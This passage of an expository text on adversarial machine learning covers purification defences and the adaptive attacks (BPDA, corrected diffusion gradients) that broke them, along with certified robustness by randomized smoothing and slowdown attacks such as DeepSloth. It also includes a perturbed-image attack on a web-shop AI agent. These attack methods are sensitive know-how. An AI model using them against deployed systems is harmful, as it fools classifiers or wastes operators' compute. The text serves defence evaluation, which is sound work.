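| ResNet trained on the basic iterative method | 87% | 74% | 32% | 6% |
| ResNet trained on FGSM, with adaptive PixelDefend | 90% | 81% | 70% | 56% |

The adaptive version leaves an image unchanged if its probability is above a threshold, which protects accuracy on clean images. Song and colleagues set the threshold using knowledge of the attacks, so this version is no longer attack-independent.

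In all these tests, the attacks used the classifier's weights but ignored the purifier. Song and colleagues also tried to attack the whole pipeline by unrolling the purification into one very deep differentiable network and running the basic iterative method through it. The gradients vanished, and after about 10 hours on 100 images, the attack returned the originals unchanged. They also thought such attacks impractical because gradient methods had already struggled to find more probable images, and because PixelCNN and the classifier were trained separately, so a change that suits one should rarely fool the other. They released their code and invited attacks.

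### Obfuscated gradients and the approximated backward pass

Within months, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner replied with *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference whose designers had reported white-box robustness without proving it. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that results from the defence's design, whereas a network trained on one-step attacks learns to mask its gradients. The table shows how an attacker can overcome each of the three kinds of obfuscated gradients.

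| Kind | Cause | Example | Attacker's remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | A step with no gradient, or a wrong one | Bit-depth reduction, JPEG compression | Substitute an approximate gradient |
| Stochastic gradients | Random changes to the input or the network | Random resizing and padding | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| Vanishing or exploding gradients | Very deep computation | PixelDefend | Rewrite the problem in other variables, or substitute an approximate gradient |

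The substitution is called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. A purifier g is supposed to return an image close to its input, so g(x) ≈ x, and the slope of g is roughly that of a function that does nothing. The attacker runs the real purifier forwards but skips it when calculating gradients:

1. Purify the current image x to get g(x).
2. Run the classifier on g(x) and calculate the slopes of the loss with respect to the pixels of g(x).
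3. Use these slopes as if they belonged to x, and take a PGD step.
4. Repeat.

For example, suppose a purifier rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth before the two-pixel classifier from the opening section is applied, and the budget is 0.06. Rounding has no useful gradient, so an ordinary gradient attack leaves the image unchanged. With BPDA, the slopes at the image (0.6, 0.4) are −1.80 and +1.35, as before. A step of 0.03 gives (0.57, 0.43), which the purifier rounds back to (0.6, 0.4), so the answer is still "lit". A second step gives (0.54, 0.46), which rounds to (0.5, 0.5). The logit for "lit" is now 0.5 and the logit for "dark" is 1, so the classifier wrongly answers "dark".

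Against PixelDefend, the method reduced an ordinarily trained classifier's accuracy to 9% at a perturbation budget of 0.031 (8 brightness levels), where Song and colleagues had reported 46%. Adding PixelDefend to a network trained by Mądry and colleagues' method did not make the network more robust. The attack has to keep the purifier in the forward pass, because dropping it from both passes, which amounts to attacking the bare classifier, was completely ineffective.

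The reasons Song and colleagues gave all concerned how hard it is to find an adversarial example. Robustness means that none exists within the perturbation budget, including any that would be too hard to find. A failed search is evidence of robustness only if it would probably have found an example if one existed, and an attack that returns its starting images has hardly searched.

The 10 hours of computation are not evidence of robustness either. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner point out that a defence is no more robust just because attacking it takes ten times as long. The computation required might deter attackers in practice, but it depends on the method, and here a better method removed most of the difficulty. Xie and colleagues' random resizing and padding is a similar case. They had called an attack averaged over many more random patterns "computationally impossible", but such an attack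 lowered the classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

The attack on PixelDefend does not settle whether Song and colleagues' idea of moving images towards the training data can help, because a better purifier might still make it work. Defense-GAN, another of the nine defences, provides more direct evidence. It replaces each input with the closest image it can find among those produced by a generator trained to imitate MNIST digits. The attackers found images close to real digits that the generator can produce but the classifier got wrong. A perfect purifier of this kind would return these images unchanged. Defense-GAN's search was imperfect and altered them, which spoiled many of the attacks, and a BPDA attack succeeded only 45% of the time.

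### A denoiser trained through the classifier

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, trained a network to remove perturbations from ImageNet photographs. Their first version learned to match the clean photograph pixel by pixel. For perturbations of up to 16 brightness levels, it reduced the average difference from the clean photograph by 62%, but Inception v3's accuracy on these images fell from 14.4% to 13.8%.

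To find out why, they measured how much each layer's output differed from its output on the clean photograph, as a fraction of the size of the clean output. On 30 test images, the small residue left by the denoiser grew from layer to layer. At the top of the network, it caused almost as much disturbance as the original perturbation, and far more than random noise did. The linear argument may explain this growth. In the earlier example with 150,528 inputs, a perturbation shifted a logit by 10.5. If a denoiser removed 62% of it evenly, the shift would still be 4, enough to multiply the odds of the wrong class by more than 50.

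Liao and colleagues therefore changed the training objective. They kept the classifier's weights fixed and trained the denoiser to minimise

L = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖₁

where x is the clean photograph, x̂ is the denoised one, and f_l is the output of a layer near the top of the classifier. One version used the last convolutional layer and another used the logits. The training set contained 210,000 perturbed images made from 30,000 photographs.

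The table gives the accuracy of Inception v3. The columns headed "own" use perturbations computed on Inception v3, in some cases together with two other networks, and those headed "transferred" use perturbations computed on Inception v4.

| Defence | Clean | Own, ε = 4 | Own, ε = 16 | Transferred, ε = 4 | Transferred, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
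| Pixel-level denoiser | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% | 72.4% | 62.0% |
| Denoiser trained on the logits | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |

The denoiser trained on the logits produced images that were further from the clean photographs, pixel by pixel, than the perturbed images were. It removed part of the perturbation and added a new one that pushed the classifier back towards the right answer. The new perturbation also helped a different network. A denoiser trained with Inception v3 raised a ResNet's accuracy at ε = 16 from 38.4% to 71.7%.

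In the 2017 NIPS contest, Liao and colleagues put a denoiser in front of each of four classifiers and averaged the logits. Their entry placed first of 107 teams, scoring 0.953 to the runner-up's 0.924, and ran faster than the other leading entries. But the contest's attackers could not compute gradients through the denoisers.

In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) attacked the denoiser and the classifier as one network. They could use ordinary PGD because the denoiser has no random steps and its gradients work normally. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, a quarter of the largest in Liao and colleagues' tests, accuracy fell to 0%, and the classifier gave the attackers' chosen label every time.

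Liao and colleagues described some of their own attacks as white-box, but acknowledged in a footnote that "oblivious" was the right term because the attacker did not know about the denoiser. Athalye and Carlini consider security against oblivious attackers useless in practice, since any serious attacker would allow for a possible defence. They argue that even a black-box attacker may know the type of defence and lack only its exact parameters. The contest result is good evidence about attackers who have to guess, although Xie and colleagues' transfer attack later fooled the contest's top three defences about half the time.

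### Purifying with diffusion models

Interest in purifiers revived with diffusion models, the image generators that learn to turn random noise into pictures by removing a little noise at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which uses such a model in two stages. It first mixes the perturbed image x′ with random noise,

x(t*) = √α · x′ + √(1 − α) · noise

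and then runs the diffusion model's denoising steps to recover a clean picture for the classifier. The time t* sets the amount of noise, and a larger t* means a smaller α. On CIFAR-10, they used a t* of 0.1, for which α is about 0.9. The noise then has a standard deviation of roughly 41 brightness levels, far more than a perturbation of 8.

Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and perturbed images never move further apart as noise increases, so enough noise should remove the perturbation. But too much noise also destroys the object in the picture, which limits how much can be added (set by t*).

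The noise hides the perturbation less well than these sizes suggest. A change of 8 levels in all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has an L₂ size of 443, or about 420 after scaling by √α. The noise has a standard deviation of only 41 along any single direction, so the perturbation is hard to detect at one pixel but measures about ten standard deviations along the attacker's direction. Whether it survives depends on the denoiser, which is itself a neural network.

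In its first evaluations, DiffPure outperformed adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it kept 70.64% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarial training of the same network without extra data. On ImageNet at 4/255, it kept 41% to 44%, depending on the classifier. It also resisted several kinds of perturbation without retraining. A ResNet-50 behind DiffPure kept 70.9% accuracy under an L₂ attack and 55.0% under an attack that slightly displaces pixels, while a ResNet-50 trained on L∞ perturbations kept 19.2% and 4.8%.

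When Nie and colleagues removed the randomness from the denoising stage, robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. They took this as a sign that randomness makes the defence stronger, but it could also mean that randomness made their attack weaker.

### Testing diffusion purifiers again

Computing gradients through dozens of denoising steps normally means storing every intermediate result, which takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method, which reconstructs the gradient by solving a second equation. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that numerical errors made the resulting attacks weak. They instead computed gradients through a version of the purifier that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, averaged them over random draws, and used them in a PGD attack. This attack reduced DiffPure's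 accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 46.84%.

DiffPure kept 81.45% accuracy under BPDA, the attack that had defeated PixelDefend. BPDA treats the purifier as if it did nothing when computing gradients, so those gradients don't reflect how the denoiser reacts to a perturbation. AutoAttack, the standard test for adversarially trained networks, reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 63.60%. Evaluating a defence with an attack that works well on a different kind of defence can therefore badly overstate its robustness.

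Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found mistakes in later attempts to compute exact gradients. In one case, rounding made the forward and backward passes run the denoiser at slightly different diffusion times. They also objected to judging a randomised defence on a single purification, because the classifier can get the same image right after one purification and wrong after the next. After correcting the gradients, they purified each image ten times and scored the results in two ways.

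| Test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues: AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim: PGD, fewer denoising steps | 46.84% |
| Kassis and colleagues: corrected gradients, majority of ten copies | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues: corrected gradients, all ten copies must be right | 17.19% |

These tests used 256 to 512 images and not always the same classifier, so small differences mean little. The last row applies to an attacker who can resubmit an image until it gets through, as a spammer can. The majority figure requires the defender to run a slow purifier ten times per image, and it is still below the 44.04% accuracy that Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network keeps under AutoAttack.

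MimicDiffusion, a later purifier, generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. The gradient of the loss therefore depends on second derivatives, which standard software does not calculate by default. Without them, the attacks in the original tests had no meaningful gradient to follow, so the tests overestimated robust accuracy at 92.67%. Kassis and colleagues restored the missing gradients and tested 128 purified copies of each image. They measured 25.78% robust accuracy when the majority vote had to be correct and 2.73% when every copy had to be.

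Kassis and colleagues also built an attack that makes smooth changes over neighbouring pixels, which the added noise hides poorly. It left at most 3.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.39% on ImageNet, even with majority voting. These figures can't be compared with those in the table, because the attack limits perturbations by LPIPS, the network-based measure of similarity, instead of a pixel norm.

More recent work on purification, such as *FlowPure* (2025), accepts that the early tests overestimated diffusion purifiers. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that researchers still disagree about how to account for randomness in such tests. *TARO* (2026) reports that its purifier holds up much better under the smooth attack, which reduced a version of DiffPure to 0.0%. For text, the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) found no published adaptive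 attack that had broken the two main diffusion purifiers, though this may only mean that few people have tried.

Keeping the choice of purifier secret offers little protection. Wang and colleagues computed perturbations through one public diffusion purifier and tested them on eight others, including smoothing filters, JPEG compression and diffusion models. At a perturbation size of 4/255, the attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. The classifier was the same in every test, so the result applies to an attacker who knows the classifier but not the purifier.

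Purifiers may still be useful where the alternative is a filter that needs less compute. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, put them in front of an AI agent that reads a web-shop page and picks one of five products. The agent uses Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that takes images and text. The attacker could change the photograph of a wrong product by up to 64 brightness levels, a visible change that leaves the product recognisable.

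| Defence | Accuracy lost on clean pages | Accuracy, attacker unaware of the defence | Accuracy, attacker aware of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Diffusion purifier | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Diffusion purifier with more noise | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |

These purifiers processed the page in overlapping tiles at its original size. Shrinking the input to 256 by 256 pixels, as earlier purifiers do, lowered accuracy on questions about text in photographs by 35.7 points, compared with 4.0 points without shrinking. Lin and colleagues describe the diffusion figures in the last column as upper bounds, because their attack had to follow gradients through the denoiser and fresh noise at every step, and a better attack might lower the figures. The test covered only 60 pages, so the 95% interval around the 57.5% runs from 45% to 70%.

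## Certified robustness through random noise

By 2018, attackers had broken defensive distillation, PixelDefend and most other defences, some of them within months of publication. Adversarial training with PGD had held up, but nobody could rule out a stronger attack that would defeat it too. A certified defence provides a proof that, for a particular input, no perturbation up to a stated size can change the model's answer, whatever method the attacker uses. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and for which there is such a proof.

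The first certified defences worked only on small networks, because Lipschitz bounds were too loose for large ones and exact methods could not handle more than about 100,000 internal values. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, introduced PixelDP, the first certified defence for a network of ImageNet size. Its proof draws on research on protecting personal data.

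### Pixels as database records

Differential privacy limits how much a published statistic can reveal about any one person. Suppose a hospital publishes how many of its patients have diabetes. Someone who knows the diagnosis of every patient but one can work out the last from the total. If the hospital adds random noise to the total, any published number is almost as likely with that patient's record as without it, so it reveals little about them. Formally, a randomised procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two databases d and d′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs,

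P(A(d) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(d′) ∈ S) + δ

A small ε keeps the two probabilities within a factor close to 1, and δ allows a small additional difference between them. Here ε and δ are privacy parameters, L is the perturbation budget and α is the perturbation, but these symbols have other meanings elsewhere in the literature on adversarial examples.

PixelDP treats an image as the database and its pixels as the records. If a classifier's scores are differentially private in this sense, changing a few pixels cannot change the scores much. The definition also works when a norm measures the difference between two images, so it can cover small changes to every pixel. PixelDP protects the pixels of one input, not the people in the training data. Phan, Thai and colleagues (2020) point this out in *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning*, which tries to protect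 both.

The randomness comes from a noise layer, which adds a random number to each value that passes through it. For L₂ perturbations, the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation

σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · Δ · L / ε

where ε may be at most 1. The sensitivity Δ is the most that the layers before the noise can stretch a change to the image. If the noise goes straight onto the pixels, Δ is 1.

The rest of the network can have any design. Anything it computes from the noisy values is as private as those values, as long as it never reuses the original image. Lecuyer and colleagues usually add the noise after the first layer. Training could then make the noise ineffective by enlarging that layer's weights, so they keep the layer's sensitivity at 1 or below. For ImageNet, they put the noise inside a small separate network trained to reproduce its input, and placed that network in front of an existing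 Inception v3, which needed only brief further training.

### The condition for a certificate

A noisy network gives different scores each time it runs, so PixelDP runs it many times, averages each label's scores and outputs the label with the highest average. The averages are stable because every score lies between 0 and 1. The average of such a score equals the area under the curve that gives, for each threshold t from 0 to 1, the probability that the score exceeds t. Differential privacy limits how far that curve can move at every threshold, so it also limits the area:

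E(A_k(x)) ≤ e^ε · E(A_k(x + α)) + δ

Here E(A_k(x)) is the average score of label k on the image x. The proof of the certificate uses this inequality twice:

1. On the perturbed image, the top label's average is at least (E(A_k(x)) − δ) / e^ε.
2. By the same inequality with the two images swapped, the average of any other label i is at most e^ε · E(A_i(x)) + δ.
3. The answer cannot change if the first number is larger than the second.

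Rearranging the third step gives Proposition 1 of the paper:

E(A_k(x)) > e^(2ε) · max_{i≠k} E(A_i(x)) + (1 + e^ε) · δ

Nobody can calculate the true averages of a large network, so PixelDP estimates them. It then applies the condition to a lower bound on the top label's average and an upper bound on the runner-up's.

If ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, with a lower bound of 0.8 on the top label's average and an upper bound of 0.2 on the runner-up's, the right-hand side is 2.718 × 0.2 + 2.649 × 0.05 = 0.676. This is less than 0.8, so the condition holds. A permitted perturbation could at most lower the top label's average to 0.455 and raise the runner-up's to 0.380, so the top label would stay ahead. To certify an L₂ budget of 0.1 with noise on the pixels, the standard deviation must be 2.537 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.507 on the 0-to-1 scale. That is about 129 brightness levels of noise per pixel value, to protect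 against a change that averages less than half a level when spread over a whole CIFAR-10 image.

The width of the bounds depends on the number of runs. With n runs, K labels and a confidence of η, one standard formula adds and subtracts

√( ln(2K / (1 − η)) / (2n) )

For 300 runs, ten labels and 95% confidence, this margin is 0.10, so measured averages of 0.9 and 0.1 would give the bounds in the example. The certificate is wrong with probability at most 1 − η, which a defender can make as small as they like by running the network more often. The parameter δ adds no further risk, because the condition already accounts for it. An attacker can still submit the same image repeatedly until sampling error produces a false certificate.

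Lecuyer and colleagues found that certifying a prediction typically took 300 runs of the network. For a CIFAR-10 network, this meant 0.42 seconds, compared with 0.01 seconds for a single run. Choosing a label without certifying it took about 25 runs.

### PixelDP's results

More noise makes larger certificates possible but lowers accuracy on clean images. Each row of the table is for networks built to withstand a particular L₂ budget.

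| Budget used to set the noise | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | ImageNet, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.5% | 77.5% |
| 0.03 | 93.3% | not tested |
| 0.1 | 87.0% | 68.3% |
| 0.3 | 70.9% | 57.7% |
| 1.0 | 44.3% | 37.7% |

The ImageNet network with noise set for a budget of 0.1 had a certified accuracy of 59% against L₂ perturbations below 0.09. The network with noise set for 0.3 had a certified accuracy of 40% at 0.2. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was about 60% at 0.1. An L₂ perturbation of 0.1 can change one colour value of one pixel by 25 levels, or a hundred values by 2.5 levels each.

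The networks did much better against actual attacks than their certificates guaranteed. Under a Carlini-Wagner attack of size 0.5, the ImageNet network built for attacks of size 0.1 kept more than 60% accuracy, while the undefended one fell to 11%. The attack averaged its gradients over 20 noise draws. Some of the gap between the certificates and the measured accuracy may exist because the attack was too weak, as it took only 100 gradient steps per search round. Later work showed that some of it also came from a loose proof.

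The certificates can also help an operator decide which answers to trust. On CIFAR-10, more than 60% of predictions had a certificate of at least 0.05, and 93.9% of those were correct. A person could check the predictions that fell short of that threshold.

### A tighter proof for the same noise

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, dropped differential privacy and analysed Gaussian noise directly. They add the noise to the pixels, run an ordinary "base" classifier on many noisy copies, and output the label it chooses most often. If the top label wins with a probability of at least p_A and every other label with at most p_B, the output cannot change within an L₂ distance of

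R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard normal curve with a fraction p of the area to its left, so Φ⁻¹(0.8) is 0.84 and Φ⁻¹(0.2) is −0.84. With the noise and bounds from the PixelDP example, the radius is 0.507 × 0.84 = 0.427. The formula also holds for average scores, so the comparison with PixelDP is fair. PixelDP certified a radius of 0.1 with the ε and δ in the example, and the best values would raise this only to about 0.12.

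Neither the classifier nor the noise has changed, only the proof. Differential privacy supplies general inequalities that hold for any computation on the noisy data, and PixelDP gives up some precision each time it uses one. Cohen and colleagues instead ask which classifier would be the worst possible one, given only that it chooses the top label with probability p_A around the original image. By an argument like the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classic result on statistical tests, it is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the perturbation. With two classes, moving the image a distance r towards that boundary lowers the top label's probability to

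Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ)

where Φ is the reverse of Φ⁻¹. In the example, this probability starts at 0.8 and reaches one half at exactly r = 0.427. Every other classifier with the same starting probability does at least as well.

No proof based on these two probabilities alone can certify a larger radius, because for any larger perturbation there is a classifier that has the same probabilities and changes its answer. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) likewise describes this certificate as the tightest possible given only the prediction probability under the noise. A particular network may still be more robust than its certificate shows. For example, Cohen and colleagues construct a smoothed classifier that always gives the same answer, even though the formula certifies only a tiny radius around one input.

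The procedure uses 100 noisy copies of an image to guess the top label and 100,000 more to estimate its probability. The chance of a false certificate is at most 0.1% per image. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the same label and σ is 0.25, the certified radius is about 0.57. Even if all the copies agree, the radius at this σ cannot exceed about 0.95, because no finite sample can establish that a probability is exactly 1.

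With this method, a ResNet-50 reached 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, compared with PixelDP's best of 16% at that radius.

### Removing the noise before classifying

Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier on noisy images because an ordinary classifier performs badly on them. An alternative is to put a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The certificate remains valid because the proof assumes nothing about the base classifier, so the denoiser and the ordinary classifier together can be treated as the base classifier.

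*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) uses a public diffusion model as the denoiser and a public image classifier, with no further training. The method matches the certificate's noise level to the corresponding step of the diffusion model, then removes all the noise in a single step. Removing it gradually, as is usual, makes sharper pictures, but it adds fresh noise along the way and invents details, which can turn the object into something else. Diffusion purifiers such as DiffPure, described in the previous section, have a similar design but no proof. Better attacks greatly reduced their measured robustness, which cannot happen to certified accuracy.

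Denoised images still differ from the photographs the classifier was trained on. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) use gradient steps much like PGD's to search for noise that the denoiser handles especially badly, then train the classifier on the resulting images. The table compares certified accuracy at several L₂ radii.

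| Method | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 | ImageNet, 2.0 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDP, 2018 | 16% | – | – | 2% | – |
| Randomized smoothing, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 43% | 22% |
| Diffusion denoiser, 2022 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 65.5% | 35.5% |
| Diffusion denoiser and hardened classifier, 2025 | 74% | 64% | 40% | 62.8% | 46.6% |

The 2022 CIFAR-10 figures come from a version whose classifier had some extra training on denoised images. The 2025 ImageNet figures come from only 100 photographs, so the 74% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way and is not clearly better than the 71.1% measured on 1,000 photographs. The gains at larger radii are more convincing. In the same 2025 tests, the new method reached 64% at a radius of 1.0, compared with 59% for the earlier method with a retrained classifier.

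No single model achieves a whole row of this table, because each figure uses the noise level that works best at that radius. In Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet tests, a σ of 0.25 gave a certified accuracy of 71.1% at a radius of 0.5 and 0% at 1.0. A σ of 1.0 gave only 50.0% at 0.5, but still gave 13.1% at 3.0. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) drops the single global noise level and reports strong results across small and large radii with modest extra computation.

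*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) also returns to differential privacy, this time to account for the information that a guided denoiser uses. In tests on 250 ImageNet photographs, taking five votes per prediction instead of one raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy.

Certified accuracy is still well below accuracy measured under attack. The best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model keeps 87.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at an L₂ budget of 0.5, about 22 points more than the best certified figure in the table. Some of the difference is probably real robustness that the proof cannot establish, and some may be errors that AutoAttack missed.

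### Small radii in large images

An L₂ radius of 0.5 covers a change of 127 levels to one colour value, or of about 4 levels to each of a thousand values. If the change is spread evenly over all 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph, each can change by only a third of a level. An 8-bit file cannot store a change that small, so the certificate covers no stored image in which every value has changed. The usual L∞ budget for ImageNet, 4/255, allows L₂ perturbations of up to 6.1, twice the largest radius in most published tests. On CIFAR-10, the usual 8/255 allows up to 1.7, and Cohen and colleagues certified only 14% of images at 1.5.

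Lecuyer and colleagues acknowledged this weakness. To match an earlier defence's L∞ certificate of 0.1 on MNIST, PixelDP would have needed an L₂ certificate of 2.8, about ten times what it could achieve. Under L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.06, PixelDP's accuracy fell to zero, while Mądry and colleagues' network still had 22%.

Higher resolution need not make the problem worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that doubling an image's height and width allows twice the noise and twice the certified radius, because averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise. The L₂ size of a fixed change to every pixel also doubles, so the radius neither grows nor shrinks relative to such a change. For this to hold, the defender must increase the noise with the resolution, but Carlini and colleagues used the same three noise levels for the tiny CIFAR-10 images and for ImageNet photographs.

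### Computation, and harms outside the certificate

A certificate takes far more computation than a prediction. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet image. Carlini and colleagues report that denoising and classifying one ImageNet image takes 1.5 seconds, and at that rate the 10,000 noisy copies for a single certificate would take about four hours on one chip. An operator can certify a test set once and then use far fewer noisy copies for each live input. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier took only 0.15 seconds per ImageNet prediction and was 65% accurate. The live predictions then have no certificates, so the operator has to assume that the test set resembles what users and attackers send.

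With so few runs, the vote is sometimes too close and the classifier abstains, as it did on 12% of clean images in that test. An attacker can exploit this with a perturbation slightly smaller than the certified radius R. The perturbation can bring the top label's probability to just above one half, so the classifier abstains most of the time. The proof still holds, because the most likely label has not changed. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the top label keeps a clear lead.

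The proof guarantees only that the top label stays the same. Within the certified radius, an attacker may still be able to lower the model's confidence substantially, as in the example where the top average could fall from 0.8 to 0.455. Systems that use a network's internal features for other tasks need separate guarantees. *Beyond Classification* (2025) notes that the original work on diffusion denoising considered only classification, and extends the tests to other tasks. A certificate also does not limit how much computation an input causes. Smoothing fixes the number of runs, but if the base classifier does more work on some inputs than on others, an attacker can make every run slower without changing the label.

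## Perturbations that slow a model down

An ordinary image classifier does the same arithmetic on every image of a given size, so on most hardware a perturbation can change its answer but not its running time. Many newer networks do less computation on easy inputs, and models that generate text do more when their answers are longer. A slowdown attack perturbs the input to make these systems compute more.

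*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares slowdown attacks with a known attack on ordinary software, in which one well-formed request makes a program take its slowest path. A limit on requests per user can stop a network flood, which needs many requests, but a slowdown attack needs only a few, and each looks normal. The model's answer can stay correct, in which case an operator who monitors only accuracy will miss the attack.

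### Networks that stop early

A multi-exit network has extra classifiers at several depths. Each one computes class probabilities from the features available at that depth. If the probabilities pass a test, the network returns its answer and skips the remaining layers. Otherwise it continues to the next exit. Deep networks outperform shallow ones mostly on harder images, so easy images don't need the extra layers.

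Suppose a network has three exits:

| Exit | Share of the full cost | Inputs that stop there | Contribution to the average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Second | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Last | 100% | 20% | 20% |

The average input uses 47.5% of the computation of a full run. An attacker who forces every input to the last exit raises average computation to about 2.1 times its normal level (100/47.5). No perturbation can raise it further, because the network has no more layers to run.

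The stopping test measures the classifier's confidence. Shallow-Deep Networks, which add a classifier after every block of an existing network, stop when the highest class probability exceeds a threshold. MSDNets, a design built for early exits, stop when the entropy of the probabilities falls below a threshold. Entropy, −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, is 0 when one class has all the probability and is highest when all classes are equally likely. A more lenient test saves more computation but causes more errors.

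### Why ordinary attacks don't cause delays

Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, used a number they call efficacy to measure how much computation a network saves. For each fraction of the full network's computation, they recorded the share of test images that had left the network by that point, and took the area under the resulting curve. An efficacy near 1 means that almost every image leaves very early, and 0 means that none leaves early. If the curve rises in steps at the exits, the area is one minus the average fraction of computation used, so the network in the table has an efficacy of 0.525. Hong and colleagues joined the points with straight lines, which makes the relation approximate.

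The first tests used existing attacks on a VGG-16 classifier with 14 exits, trained on CIFAR-10. The L∞ budget was 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 8 brightness levels. PGD, the standard many-step gradient attack, lowered accuracy from 89% to 29% but raised efficacy only from 0.77 to 0.79. A version of PGD that attacks all the exits together lowered accuracy to 10% and raised efficacy to 0.85. On a ResNet-56, this version raised efficacy from 0.52 to 0.82, so the average computation fell from roughly 48% of a full run to 18%.

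PGD pushes the network towards a wrong class, and a strong push makes the early classifiers confident in that class. Confident mistakes pass the stopping test just as confident correct answers do, so the network stops early even when it is wrong.

### Uncertainty at every exit

Hong and colleagues kept PGD's small steps and clipping but changed its goal. Their attack, DeepSloth, pushes every early exit towards the uniform distribution u, which gives each of the m classes a probability of 1/m. This distribution has the lowest possible confidence and the highest possible entropy, so it fails both kinds of stopping test. Each step is

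vᵗ⁺¹ = Π(vᵗ − α · sign(∇ᵥ Σᵢ J(Fᵢ(x + vᵗ), u)))

where v is the perturbation, Fᵢ gives the probabilities at exit i, and Π returns v to the budget. J is the cross-entropy between those probabilities and u, which is −Σⱼ uⱼ log pⱼ. The paper prints a plus sign before α, but raising this loss would move the outputs away from uniform, so the step has to lower it.

With three classes, an exit that outputs 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has a loss of 3.08. The loss is the same whichever class has the 0.98, so a confident mistake is no better for the attack than a confident correct answer. The minimum, 1.10, occurs only when all three probabilities are equal.

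The table gives efficacy and accuracy for attackers with full access to the victim. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. The thresholds allow each network to lose at most 5% of its best accuracy.

| Perturbation | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | MSDNet, CIFAR-10 | VGG-16, Tiny ImageNet | MSDNet, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77, 88% | 0.89, 85% | 0.39, 57% | 0.64, 55% |
| One for each image | 0.01, 13% | 0.06, 17% | 0.00, 2% | 0.06, 7% |
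| One for each class | 0.47, 35% | 0.82, 32% | 0.20, 28% | 0.41, 21% |
| One for all images | 0.62, 65% | 0.85, 65% | 0.31, 47% | 0.58, 46% |

With a separate perturbation for each image, DeepSloth raises VGG-16's average computation on CIFAR-10 from roughly 23% of a full run to 99%, a more than fourfold increase. It also sharply reduces accuracy, although it is not optimised to cause errors.

An attacker can preserve accuracy by aiming for a slightly uneven distribution that favours the true class. On VGG-16, this version left accuracy at 81% and still lowered efficacy to 0.02. A version that favoured a wrong class gave 4% accuracy and an efficacy of 0.01. The first version suits an attacker who wants to harm the company that pays for the computation but not the people who use the answers.

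Computing a separate perturbation for each image takes the attacker many passes through the network, more work than the attack makes the victim do. The attacker can instead compute a single perturbation for all images, which took about two seconds on one chip, but it is much weaker. It lowered VGG-16's efficacy on CIFAR-10 by 0.15 and MSDNet's by only 0.04. Random noise of the same size lowered efficacy by at most about 3%. With more lenient thresholds, the reusable perturbation lowered VGG-16's efficacy only from 0.89 to 0.86, but those thresholds reduced clean accuracy from 88% to 79% and didn't help against perturbations made for each image.

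### Sending every image to the cloud

The attack does more harm when early exits save communication as well as computation. Some designs place the first part of a network on a small device and the rest on a cloud server. The device sends an image to the server only if the first exit's prediction has low confidence.

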